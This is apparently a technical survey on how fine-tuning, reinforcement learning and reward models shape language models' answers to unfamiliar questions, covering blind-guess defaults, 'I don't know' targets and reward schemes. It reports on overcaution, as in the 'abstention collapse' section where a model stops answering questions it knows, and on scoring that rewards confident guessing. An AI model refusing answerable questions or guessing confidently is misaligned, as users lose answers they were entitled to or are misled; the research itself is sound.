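For a familiar question, the base model already links the question to its answer, so fine-tuning only has to make the model output what it knows. It has no such link for an unfamiliar question. Until it memorises the individual examples, it has no basis for answering one unfamiliar question differently from another. It can still reduce its total loss by finding the guess that works best for the whole group:

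$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call $P_{\text{unf}}$ a "blind guess" because $P$ does not depend on $x_i$.

SFT uses cross-entropy loss. Let $f_y$ be the share of unfamiliar examples that have target $y$. The average loss of a guess $P$ is then

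$$-\sum_y f_y\log P(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y f_y\log f_y}_{\text{entropy of the targets}}+\underbrace{\sum_y f_y\log\frac{f_y}{P(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence of }P\text{ from }f}.$$

The entropy does not depend on the model's prediction. The KL divergence is zero when $P=f$ and positive otherwise. So $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the frequency of each target among the unfamiliar examples, and the remaining loss is the entropy of those targets.

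In a multiple-choice test with targets spread evenly over A to D, that loss is $\log 4\approx1.39$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If half the targets are B and half are C, it is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. The table compares three guesses.

| Guess | Loss with targets spread over A–D | Loss with targets half B, half C |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each letter | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 50% B, 50% C | Infinite | 0.69 |
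| 90% B, the rest shared equally | 2.58 | 1.75 |

When the targets are half B and half C, a model that guesses evenly among all four options has twice the loss of one that splits its probability between B and C. A confident guess of B does even worse, although B is right half the time. Cross-entropy therefore favours hedged probabilities on unfamiliar examples. Users don't see the hedging because the model outputs a single letter and nothing marks it as a guess, which is the silent failure that Gao described.

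### What the guess looks like for open questions

The unfamiliar examples in a trivia dataset have many different targets, such as people, rivers and years. Taken literally, $P_{\text{unf}}$ mixes them all, so the model would sometimes answer a question about a river with the name of an actor. It can easily do better, because the wording of the question indicates what type of answer fits. A more realistic version lets the guess depend on the question type $r$:

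$$P_{\text{unf}}(y\mid r)=\frac{\text{number of unfamiliar examples of type }r\text{ with target }y}{\text{number of unfamiliar examples of type }r}.$$

Suppose that half of the unfamiliar questions ask for a birthplace, with ten equally common towns as targets, and half ask for an occupation, with five equally common jobs as targets. Guessing from the overall target frequencies, regardless of question type, gives an average loss of 2.65 nats. Taking the question type into account lowers the loss to $\tfrac12\log10+\tfrac12\log5\approx1.96$ nats, without any information about the individual people.

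Models do learn guesses of this kind. When Zucchet and colleagues trained models on fictional biographies, the loss plateaued at the level such a guess would achieve. Real questions often contain further clues, such as a Norwegian-sounding name, which makes a Norwegian town a more likely answer.

For open questions, the default is a distribution over plausible answers of the right type. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any plausible wrong answer is consistent with it, and a base model gives plausible wrong answers even without fine-tuning. A good test needs unfamiliar targets that the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce.

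### Changing the unfamiliar targets on MMLU

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU. In both, half of the examples were familiar and half unfamiliar, and the familiar targets were spread evenly over A to D. In one version, the unfamiliar targets were also spread evenly, but in the other they were half B and half C. MMLU has no training split, so the researchers trained on its evaluation split and tested on its validation split.

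Both models gave the correct letter a higher probability on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread targets moved toward predicting each letter with 25% probability, while the model trained on B and C moved toward 50% for each of those two letters. The researchers plotted the results separately for each correct letter, and the second model moved toward B and C even when the correct answer was A or D. The shift therefore cannot come from a test set with too many B and C answers.

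The even targets are a weak test, because a model that doesn't know the answer might spread its probability evenly anyway. The B and C targets are much more informative, and they also help show which training examples determine the default. Over the whole training set, including the familiar half, the targets were 12.5% A, 37.5% B, 37.5% C and 12.5% D. If the model had learned one default from all its training data, its predictions should have approached these frequencies instead of an even split between B and C.

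The experiment's findings are limited because Kang and colleagues do not say whether they selected unfamiliar questions whose correct answer was B or C, or replaced the correct letters of other questions. This does not affect $P_{\text{unf}}$, which depends only on the targets. But many of their unfamiliar examples were partly familiar, so replacing letters would have trained the model to contradict what it partly knew.

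The main curves average over many questions. An average of 50% B and 50% C could mean that the model splits its probability evenly between B and C on every question, as the hypothesis predicts, or that it puts nearly all of its probability on B for half of the questions and on C for the rest. The plots include standard deviations, which help to distinguish these cases. In either case, the unfamiliar targets changed which letters the model chose.

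### Where the "I don't know" targets go

For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the targets. The names in the first column are only for convenience.

| Model | Training targets | Output as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| True-answer | Correct answers to all questions | More and more wrong answers |
| Targeted | Correct answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
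| Random | "I don't know" for a random subset of all questions, correct answers to the rest | No change in the pattern of replies with familiarity |

The random model was trained with the same share of "I don't know" targets as the targeted model. The unchanging pattern must be its abstention rate, because the model could not have answered unfamiliar questions correctly as often as familiar ones.

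The targeted model abstains on unfamiliar questions because of which training questions had "I don't know" targets, not how many did. Comparing it with the true-answer model cannot establish this, because the true-answer model trained on no such targets. Training often on this reply might make any model more cautious in general and most likely to use the reply when it is least sure. But the random model trained on the reply equally often and did not abstain more on unfamiliar questions.

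A hypothetical dataset shows why the random model's abstention rate stays flat. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 training questions are unfamiliar. The targeted model trains on "I don't know" for exactly those 4,000. The random model also has 4,000 such targets, but on average 1,600 fall on unfamiliar questions and 2,400 on familiar ones, which is 40% of each group. Unless it memorises which questions have this target, the random model fits its training data best by abstaining 40% of the time on every question, including those it could answer correctly.

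The control does not show how the targeted model decides when to abstain. The model might use some internal sign that it lacks the answer, or it might learn that questions with obscure names or certain wording usually have "I don't know" as their target, since such questions are more likely to be unfamiliar. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training a model on abstention targets chosen according to what a different model knows. This change should matter little if the model relies on surface features that make questions hard for most models, but its abstentions should match its own knowledge less well if it relies on an internal sign that it lacks the answer.

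### Constant predictions in earlier networks

The idea of a default has a precursor in work that was mostly on images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied what networks predict for inputs that are increasingly unlike their training data. (Three of the authors also worked on the fine-tuning study.) They found that the predictions often approach the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the average loss over all $N$ training examples:

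$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal{L}(f,y_i).$$

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, this is the frequency of each label in the training data.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a network on clean photographs and then gave it pictures of cars with more and more noise. Its predictions moved toward the frequency of each label in the training data, rather than toward confidence in an arbitrary wrong label. The same trend appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions. Only one of the datasets contained text, and for that the researchers used DistilBERT, a small language model. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training set. They also found exceptions to the trend, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a network fail.

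Some of the networks predicted a number along with its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became more unusual. This fits a return to the best constant prediction, which has high uncertainty. It does not fit the simpler explanation that unusual inputs make all outputs smaller, although that would explain why a classifier's scores become nearly equal.

#### How a network could revert to a constant

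Each layer of such a network multiplies its input $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector, called the bias. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that in the later layers, $W\phi(x)$ was smaller for unusual inputs, because more of $\phi(x)$ lay in directions that $W$ maps close to zero. The biases then dominated the output. The researchers also calculated what a network would output from its later biases alone, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

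Researchers used networks' tendency to fall back on a default answer for unfamiliar inputs to make an image classifier more cautious. They gave a reward of +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained a network to predict the reward of each choice. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label earns an average of $0.1(1)+0.9(-4)=-3.5$, so abstaining is the better default. This network abstained more often as the images became more unusual. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because no training image had abstention as its label.

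#### Why the default follows the unfamiliar examples

The default depends on the whole training set in the earlier study, but only on the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning study. The TriviaQA results favour the second explanation for language models. The targeted and random models had the same overall share of "I don't know" targets, so they would have had the same default if it depended on the whole training set.

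The difference probably arises because familiar examples have little loss left to reduce once the model has learned the question format, so the unfamiliar examples determine most of whatever the outputs for all questions share. Kang, Setlur and colleagues derive a similar result for a simplified two-class network with a bias in its final layer. Only the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin determine that bias, so it matches the overall label frequencies only if the labels of those examples do. In fine-tuning, unfamiliar examples seem most likely to play this role.

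Suppose a model adds two sets of scores for the letters A to D. One set is the same for every question, and the other reflects what the model knows about the question it is answering. Training on unfamiliar examples whose targets are B and C sets the shared scores to −3, 0, 0 and −3. On a familiar question whose answer is A, the model's knowledge adds 8 to the score for A, which gives A a probability of 98.6%. On an unfamiliar question it adds nothing, so B and C each get 47.6%. The model does not need a separate step to recognise that the question is unfamiliar.

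This mechanism remains a conjecture for language models. Kang and colleagues recorded the models' outputs but did not test whether the models' internal representations shrink. Llama 2 lacks the bias vectors that dominate in the earlier account, and it rescales its hidden states before each layer, so a shared default would have to arise in some other way. One possibility is the shift of attention away from names that Ghosal and colleagues described, which would leave the model with whatever answers are common for the relation.

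### Evidence from other models

Kang and colleagues repeated their TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B, another model from 2023, and found the same pattern. There seems to be no independent replication on a newer model, though one may exist. The main support for $P_{\text{unf}}$ therefore comes from one research group and two base models of similar size.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 facts that it had failed to produce, with the correct answers as targets. The facts came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. When the training data was biased toward certain entities, the model tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers. It also became more confident and declined to answer in only a few cases.

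$P_{\text{unf}}$ would predict both results. A target common among the unfamiliar examples should become a common guess, and a set of targets without refusals should make refusals rarer. But Pletenev and colleagues designed their experiments to measure how many facts a model can learn without losing others, and did not compare models whose training sets differed only in the unfamiliar targets. Training on any short answers, familiar or not, might also make an instruction-tuned model less likely to refuse.

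Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 provide only indirect support. Those models learned the question format before the unfamiliar facts, so for a time a shared guess would have been their best option. The forgetting results don't show whether the models adopted one.

### Partly familiar questions

The account fits entirely unfamiliar questions best because, according to the derivation, a model benefits from adopting the blind guess only if its own knowledge of the question gives a higher loss. For example, Kang and colleagues might class an MMLU question as unfamiliar even though the base model gives the correct letter a probability of 65%. The loss on that question is already 0.43, so adopting the blind guess would raise it to 1.39 for an even guess or 0.69 for a guess split between B and C.

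A default can still override partial knowledge at test time. In the illustration with shared scores, suppose the model's knowledge adds only 1 to the score for A. If the shared scores were equal, A would be the top answer, with a probability of 48%. With the shared scores learned from B and C targets, A's probability falls to 6%. Combining knowledge with the default in a different way would give a different result, and the plots alone do not show how a real model combines them.

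Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi provide some evidence that a model's partial knowledge can also determine its answer. In their experiment with gene function terms, the model initially gave the wrong identifier for 379 terms that were not in the training set. Over 20 epochs of training on other terms, it produced the correct identifier for 22 of them (5.8%) at least once. It was much more likely to do so if it had occasionally produced that identifier before fine-tuning, when the researchers sampled its answers at a high temperature. It was also more likely to produce the correct identifier if that identifier was more common.

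Gene Ontology identifiers contain seven digits, so a blind guess would almost never be correct. For these 22 terms, fine-tuning must have made existing knowledge easier to produce. A model that always answered from a distribution shared by all the terms could not produce that knowledge. So a fact that a base model stores but cannot recall may not behave like a fact it has never seen, even if the model gets both wrong in an initial test.

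### Questions unlike the training data

The hypothesis covers questions that resemble the fine-tuning data in style but require facts the base model lacks. Kang and colleagues expect the model to produce nonsensical output for questions that don't resemble the fine-tuning data. They tested only held-out questions from the same dataset, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to abstain on unfamiliar trivia will also abstain when a user asks for the biography of an obscure person.

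Given a very unusual request, a language model may continue the text in one of the many other ways it learned during pre-training, instead of falling back on the default from fine-tuning. The earlier image experiments, which suggest a return to a constant prediction on very unusual inputs, therefore don't settle how a language model will respond.

The type of question can matter even within one dataset. If a model's guess depends on the type, a model trained to answer "I don't know" only for unfamiliar birthplaces could learn to abstain on birthplaces and still invent the founders of companies. A learned default might also be weaker on relations outside the training set. Gekhman and colleagues found that forgetting was weaker on such relations, but they measured forgetting of known facts, so their result is poor evidence about answers to unknown questions.

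### After the model has memorised its examples

The derivation of $P_{\text{unf}}$ assumes that the model cannot distinguish one unfamiliar example from another. This assumption is reasonable for training up to the early-stopping point, when Gekhman and colleagues' model had fitted few of its Unknown examples. Kang and colleagues do not report how many epochs they used or how many unfamiliar targets their models had memorised, so their experiments can't show whether models still default to $P_{\text{unf}}$ after memorising those targets.

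Once a model reproduces every target, its training loss no longer depends on how good its blind guess is. The model could still use that guess for new questions, but training does little to preserve it. Zucchet and colleagues found that models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals. At this stage, a model might confidently name one town for each new person instead of spreading its probability over all the common towns. Each such prediction would differ from $P_{\text{unf}}$, although across many people the towns might still occur in about the same proportions as in the training targets.

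The results for Llama 3.1 suggest that frequent targets can keep their influence even after the model has learned the training facts. Pletenev and colleagues report that, without additional training examples, the model learned 98% of the facts in the set of 3,000 and all of those in the set of 500. Since it memorised nearly everything in most of their runs, its tendency to fall back on overrepresented answers probably did not depend on a failure to learn those facts. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not set out to track how the tendency changed as memorisation progressed.

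Memorisation should be less of a problem when all the unfamiliar targets are "I don't know". These targets have zero entropy, so a model that gives this reply to every unfamiliar question has no loss left to reduce by memorising individual examples. By contrast, a guess spread evenly over 100 towns leaves a loss of 4.61 nats, which further training can reduce only by teaching the model about individual people. In practice, some loss would remain even with "I don't know" targets, because the model cannot perfectly separate questions just above the familiarity cut-off from those just below it.

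A direct test would be to continue training in the MMLU experiment with B and C targets until the model has memorised every example, recording its answers to new unfamiliar questions after each epoch. If the default depends on the examples being hard to tell apart, the preference for B and C should weaken as the model memorises the examples. If the preference remains, it must have become a more lasting habit.

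## The same default under reinforcement learning and in reward models

A model trained with reinforcement learning can still guess at questions it cannot answer. Whether it guesses or abstains depends largely on how the reward for abstaining compares with the average reward for a guess.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to the training prompts, a scoring function gives each reply a number called a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. When checking every reply is too slow or expensive, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score from the prompt and the reply. The reward model then has to score text about subjects it has no information on.

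### The reply with the highest average reward

Under SFT, the best blind guess matches the frequencies of the unfamiliar targets. Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. If $r_i(y)$ is the reward for giving reply $y$ to question $x_i$, the default becomes

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\max_P\sum_{x_i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\sum_y P(y)\,r_i(y).$$

This sum is linear in $P$, so the best guess puts all its probability on the reply with the highest average reward, unless several replies tie. Suppose the correct letter is B for 40% of the unfamiliar questions and A, C or D for 20% each. The best guess gives B a probability of 40% under cross-entropy, but 100% under a reward for correct answers.

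To test the reward version, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They added a fifth option, E, to the MMLU questions, which the model could choose to abstain. Two reward schemes both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns on average

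$$\tfrac14(2)+\tfrac34(-3)=-1.75,$$

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The default should therefore be to guess in the first scheme and to abstain in the second.

A model with some knowledge of a question can do better than a random guess. If its answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$ on average. In the second scheme, this exceeds 0 only when $p>0.6$, so the model should answer only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. In the first scheme, answering beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For rewards $r_c$, $r_w$ and $r_a$ for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the threshold is

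$$p>\frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}.$$

The trained models behaved as predicted. On familiar MMLU questions, both favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme guessed more randomly, while the model trained under the second chose E more often. On TriviaQA, where models abstained by replying "I don't know", the first scheme again led to wrong guesses and the second to abstentions.

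This tests the effect of the unfamiliar examples less specifically than the SFT experiments do, because the reward for abstaining changed on every question. However, when a model is almost certain of an answer, giving it is the best choice under both schemes, so the change alters the best reply only on questions where the model is less sure.

The starting model also matters, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model sometimes produces. Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues used SFT to make the model choose E half the time on MMLU and say "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce wrong answers to open-ended questions, mainly because the base model rarely said "I don't know".

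### Scoring that rewards guessing

Like the first scheme, most benchmarks treat an abstention as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep guessing after developers have tried to train them not to. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, since at least one answer has some chance of being right. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other, WildBench, could give partial credit.

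They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $t$. The second scheme of Kang and colleagues is equivalent to this rule with $t=0.6$, because halving its rewards gives +1 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, and $0.6/0.4=1.5$.

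*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone favours o4-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

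They also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain when the answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy for all four, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. But with a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy scores can therefore favour a model that guesses more, but these results don't show how much such scores influenced the training of existing models. Measuring that influence would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

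### Ranking abstention above a wrong answer

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with either a binary or a ternary reward. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other reply, while the ternary reward gave 0 for abstaining instead. The table shows averages over four question sets, which the models answered without retrieved documents.

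| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the binary reward, the model learned to answer everything, as it did after SFT on correct answers. The ternary reward removed most wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point compared with the model before training.

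The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward scores them all −1 and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions score below average and become less likely. The binary reward can therefore only discourage abstention, whereas the ternary reward encourages it in groups with no correct answer.

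Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, the question set they used for training, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The thresholds below follow from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

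They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But they score the models by the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which also counts abstentions as 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

Some later methods set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. In *TIAR* (2026), it ranges from +1 when all of the model's attempted answers are wrong to −1 when all are correct. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sets the reward for abstaining to one minus the model's estimated chance of being right, before a further adjustment. Without that adjustment, answering and abstaining earn the same on average in both methods when the model has a 50% chance of being right, as with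 the ternary reward. Both methods strengthen the incentive to answer above that threshold and to abstain below it.

#### What the expected reward leaves out

The average reward does not fully determine what a trained model does. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward of 1 for answering correctly or expressing uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that always abstained would receive the maximum reward. Yet Qwen3-8B continued to answer some questions, and its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. According to the paper, the model kept its confident answers and abstained on the others because this was the easiest way to raise its reward with little change to its behaviour.

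Other models change much more abruptly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, Granite-3.3-2B never abstained on medical multiple-choice questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when it was +0.3. Qwen-3-4B abstained on only 41% of the questions at +0.3.

### When abstention spreads to familiar questions

A model can also apply a default that suits unfamiliar questions to questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually answered correctly and ones it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 held-out questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The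 model still had the knowledge, since it was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

A control run removed the reward signal from the difficult questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on difficult questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

Their explanation is that a model can learn a tendency to abstain that applies to all questions, and that this tendency is hard to reverse. Write the probability of answering as $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ is a score. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the expected reward changes with $v$ at the rate

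$$\sigma(v)\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\bigl[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda\bigr].$$

When the model answers half the time, the product of the first two factors is 0.25. When it answers one time in a thousand, the product is about 0.001, so even a question it would certainly get right pushes it very little toward answering. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its pull on $v$ contains the same two factors and shrinks along with the reward signal.

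One run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 steps before the median probability of answering returned to 1.0, so the collapse is not always permanent.

Che and colleagues tested only Qwen 2.5 models, which had to use their first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because its training questions probably did not make answering every question a losing strategy. *KARL* (2026) also reports "abstention collapse" with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so a mild penalty does not guarantee that a model will avoid it.

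One remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$, then withhold low-confidence answers when people use it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of this kind, $Y-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

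$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(p-c)$, so the reward is highest when the model reports $p$, its true chance of being right. Users can then choose any confidence threshold without retraining the model. Reinforced Hesitation, by contrast, trains a separate model for each penalty size, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

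Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a similar reward that gave more weight to correctness. The share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy also rose. They measured confidence with a probe on the model's hidden states, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

### What a reward model predicts for unfamiliar text

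In the experiments so far, each short answer could be checked against a known one, but scoring long texts such as biographies usually requires a reward model. When that model lacks the knowledge to judge a text, its score should default to the typical reward in the training examples it also lacked the knowledge to judge.

Kang and colleagues trained reward models on MMLU and TriviaQA to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar examples had correct answers. The unfamiliar examples had only correct answers in one training set and only wrong answers in another. On familiar test questions, both models distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, the first model's predictions moved toward 1 and the second's toward 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

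Overrating claims is likely to do more harm than underrating them. Suppose the reward for a biography is +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, and the reward model scores each claim by its estimated probability of being true. If it assigns 80% to a claim that has only a 20% chance of being true, the claim earns $2(0.8)-3(0.2)=+1$ instead of −2, and reinforcement learning teaches the language model to include claims like it. If the reward model makes the opposite mistake, a claim that is probably true earns −2 and the language model learns to leave it out, which makes the biography less informative but not less accurate.

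#### Building a conservative reward model

Kang and colleagues call a reward model conservative if it avoids overrating unfamiliar text. They build one in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model to perform the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Sample replies from this model to a set of prompts.
3. Label the replies with their true rewards.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled replies, starting from the same base model.

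The last step matters because the writer and the reward model then lack the same knowledge. When the writer gets a prompt about an obscure person, it makes mostly false claims, which receive low rewards. The reward model cannot judge these claims, so it learns to give low rewards to unfamiliar text. If a more knowledgeable model had written the training text, many of the unfamiliar claims would have been true, and the reward model would have learned to give high rewards to claims it could not judge.

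"Conservative" slightly overstates what this procedure guarantees. The best default is the average reward for unfamiliar text in the training set. This average is low because the writer usually gets such claims wrong, so the default is a realistic estimate for that writer rather than a deliberately pessimistic one. If reinforcement learning later makes the writer more accurate, the default could become too low.

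#### Results on biographies and plots

Kang and colleagues tested the method on short biographies and on plots of books and films, using Llama 2 7B. An automated system called FActScore split each text into claims and labelled them as true or false. It was too slow and expensive to score every reply during reinforcement learning, so they used it to label 10,000 examples for each reward model. They compared a conservative reward model with a standard one, which they trained on text by GPT-3.5. Starting from the same SFT model, reinforcement learning with each reward model produced these average shares of true claims:

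| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true claims, but the one with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. It also produced at least as many true claims as the SFT model, so its higher share of true claims isn't just a result of writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet programme, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

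As the hypothesis predicts, the standard reward model greatly overrated unfamiliar text from the SFT model, and the conservative one did not. But the conservative one was trained on Llama 2 text and then scored text from a version of Llama 2, whereas the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5 text and then scored text with a different style and different kinds of mistakes. Some of its errors could come from this mismatch rather than from high rewards on unfamiliar examples. Training both reward models on Llama 2 text, but removing most of the false unfamiliar claims from one training set, would separate the two explanations. The MMLU and TriviaQA experiments show more directly that unfamiliar examples determine a reward model's default, but those reward models were not used to train another model.

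Training a reward model still requires many labels, but it avoids rewriting each long SFT target to leave out what the base model doesn't know.

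## Choosing targets for short answers

When answers are short, developers can change the SFT targets directly. If a training question is unfamiliar to the model, they can keep its true answer as the target, remove the example, or replace the target with "I don't know".

| Treatment | Effect on facts the model knew | Effect on questions it never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the true answer | Little harm at early stopping, forgetting once the model has learned the new facts | Specific guesses, mostly wrong |
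| Remove the example | Little forgetting even after long training | No example of what to reply, so probably guesses |
| Replace the target with "I don't know" | Little sign of forgetting, but the model refuses some questions it could answer | More refusals and fewer wrong answers |

Stopping training early makes it fairly safe to keep the true answers, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when a training set mixes many tasks with different best stopping points.

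Removing unfamiliar examples helped PaLM 2-S retain facts it already knew, but it doesn't teach a model what to do when it lacks an answer. The model will probably guess, because every remaining target is a specific answer. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on HighlyKnown examples alone, the model failed on 99.4% of the Unknown test questions. Their scoring also counts refusals as failures, but a base model that was never trained to refuse probably gave few.

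### What "I don't know" targets cost in PaLM 2-S

Gekhman and colleagues tested replacement by changing the target of every Unknown example to "I don't know" in the training set that was half Known and half Unknown. At early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on true answers answered every question and got 43.0% right.

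The rise from 43.0% to 61.8% makes the new model look better than it is, because the two percentages cover different sets of questions. The new model answers $0.587\times0.618=36.3\%$ of all test questions correctly and $0.587\times0.382=22.4\%$ incorrectly. The remaining entries in the table come from the same calculation at convergence.

| Unknown targets and training length | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
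|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers, convergence | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", convergence | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At early stopping, replacement gives up 6.7 points of correct answers to avoid 34.6 points of wrong ones. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. Replacement is then better if

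$$36.3-22.4c>43.0-57.0c,\quad\text{so}\quad c>\frac{6.7}{34.6}\approx0.19.$$

The exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Most factual questions seem to meet this condition easily, since a user who believes a wrong answer is usually worse off than one who gets no answer.

At convergence, the break-even penalty falls to $4.4/40.0\approx0.11$. Replacement looks better here mainly because the model trained on true answers has got worse, and a developer could have stopped training that model early. Compared with the early-stopped version, the converged "I don't know" model breaks even at $8.6/35.8\approx0.24$.

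Accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% throughout. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that replacement reduces overfitting, as expected when identical targets give the model no new facts to memorise. After long training, however, the model answered fewer questions, giving 1.9 points fewer correct answers and 1.2 points fewer wrong ones. Early stopping therefore remains the better choice unless a wrong answer does more harm than about 1.6 correct answers do good.

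The model refused some questions that the base model had some knowledge of. It refused 41.3% of the test questions, but only 33.0% of the test set is Unknown, so at least 8.3% of the test set was Known questions that it refused. Many of these may have been WeaklyKnown questions that it would have got wrong anyway. If the two models agree on the questions they both answer, the model trained on true answers would have been right on about 16% of the questions the other model refused ($6.7/41.3$).

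### Which known facts to keep

Whatever developers do with the unfamiliar examples, they also have to decide which familiar ones to train on. Gekhman and colleagues got better results from facts the model knew less reliably than from the facts it knew best. The table shows accuracy at early stopping and, in the last column, after 50 epochs.

| Trained only on | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | All, after 50 epochs |
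|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 43.2% |
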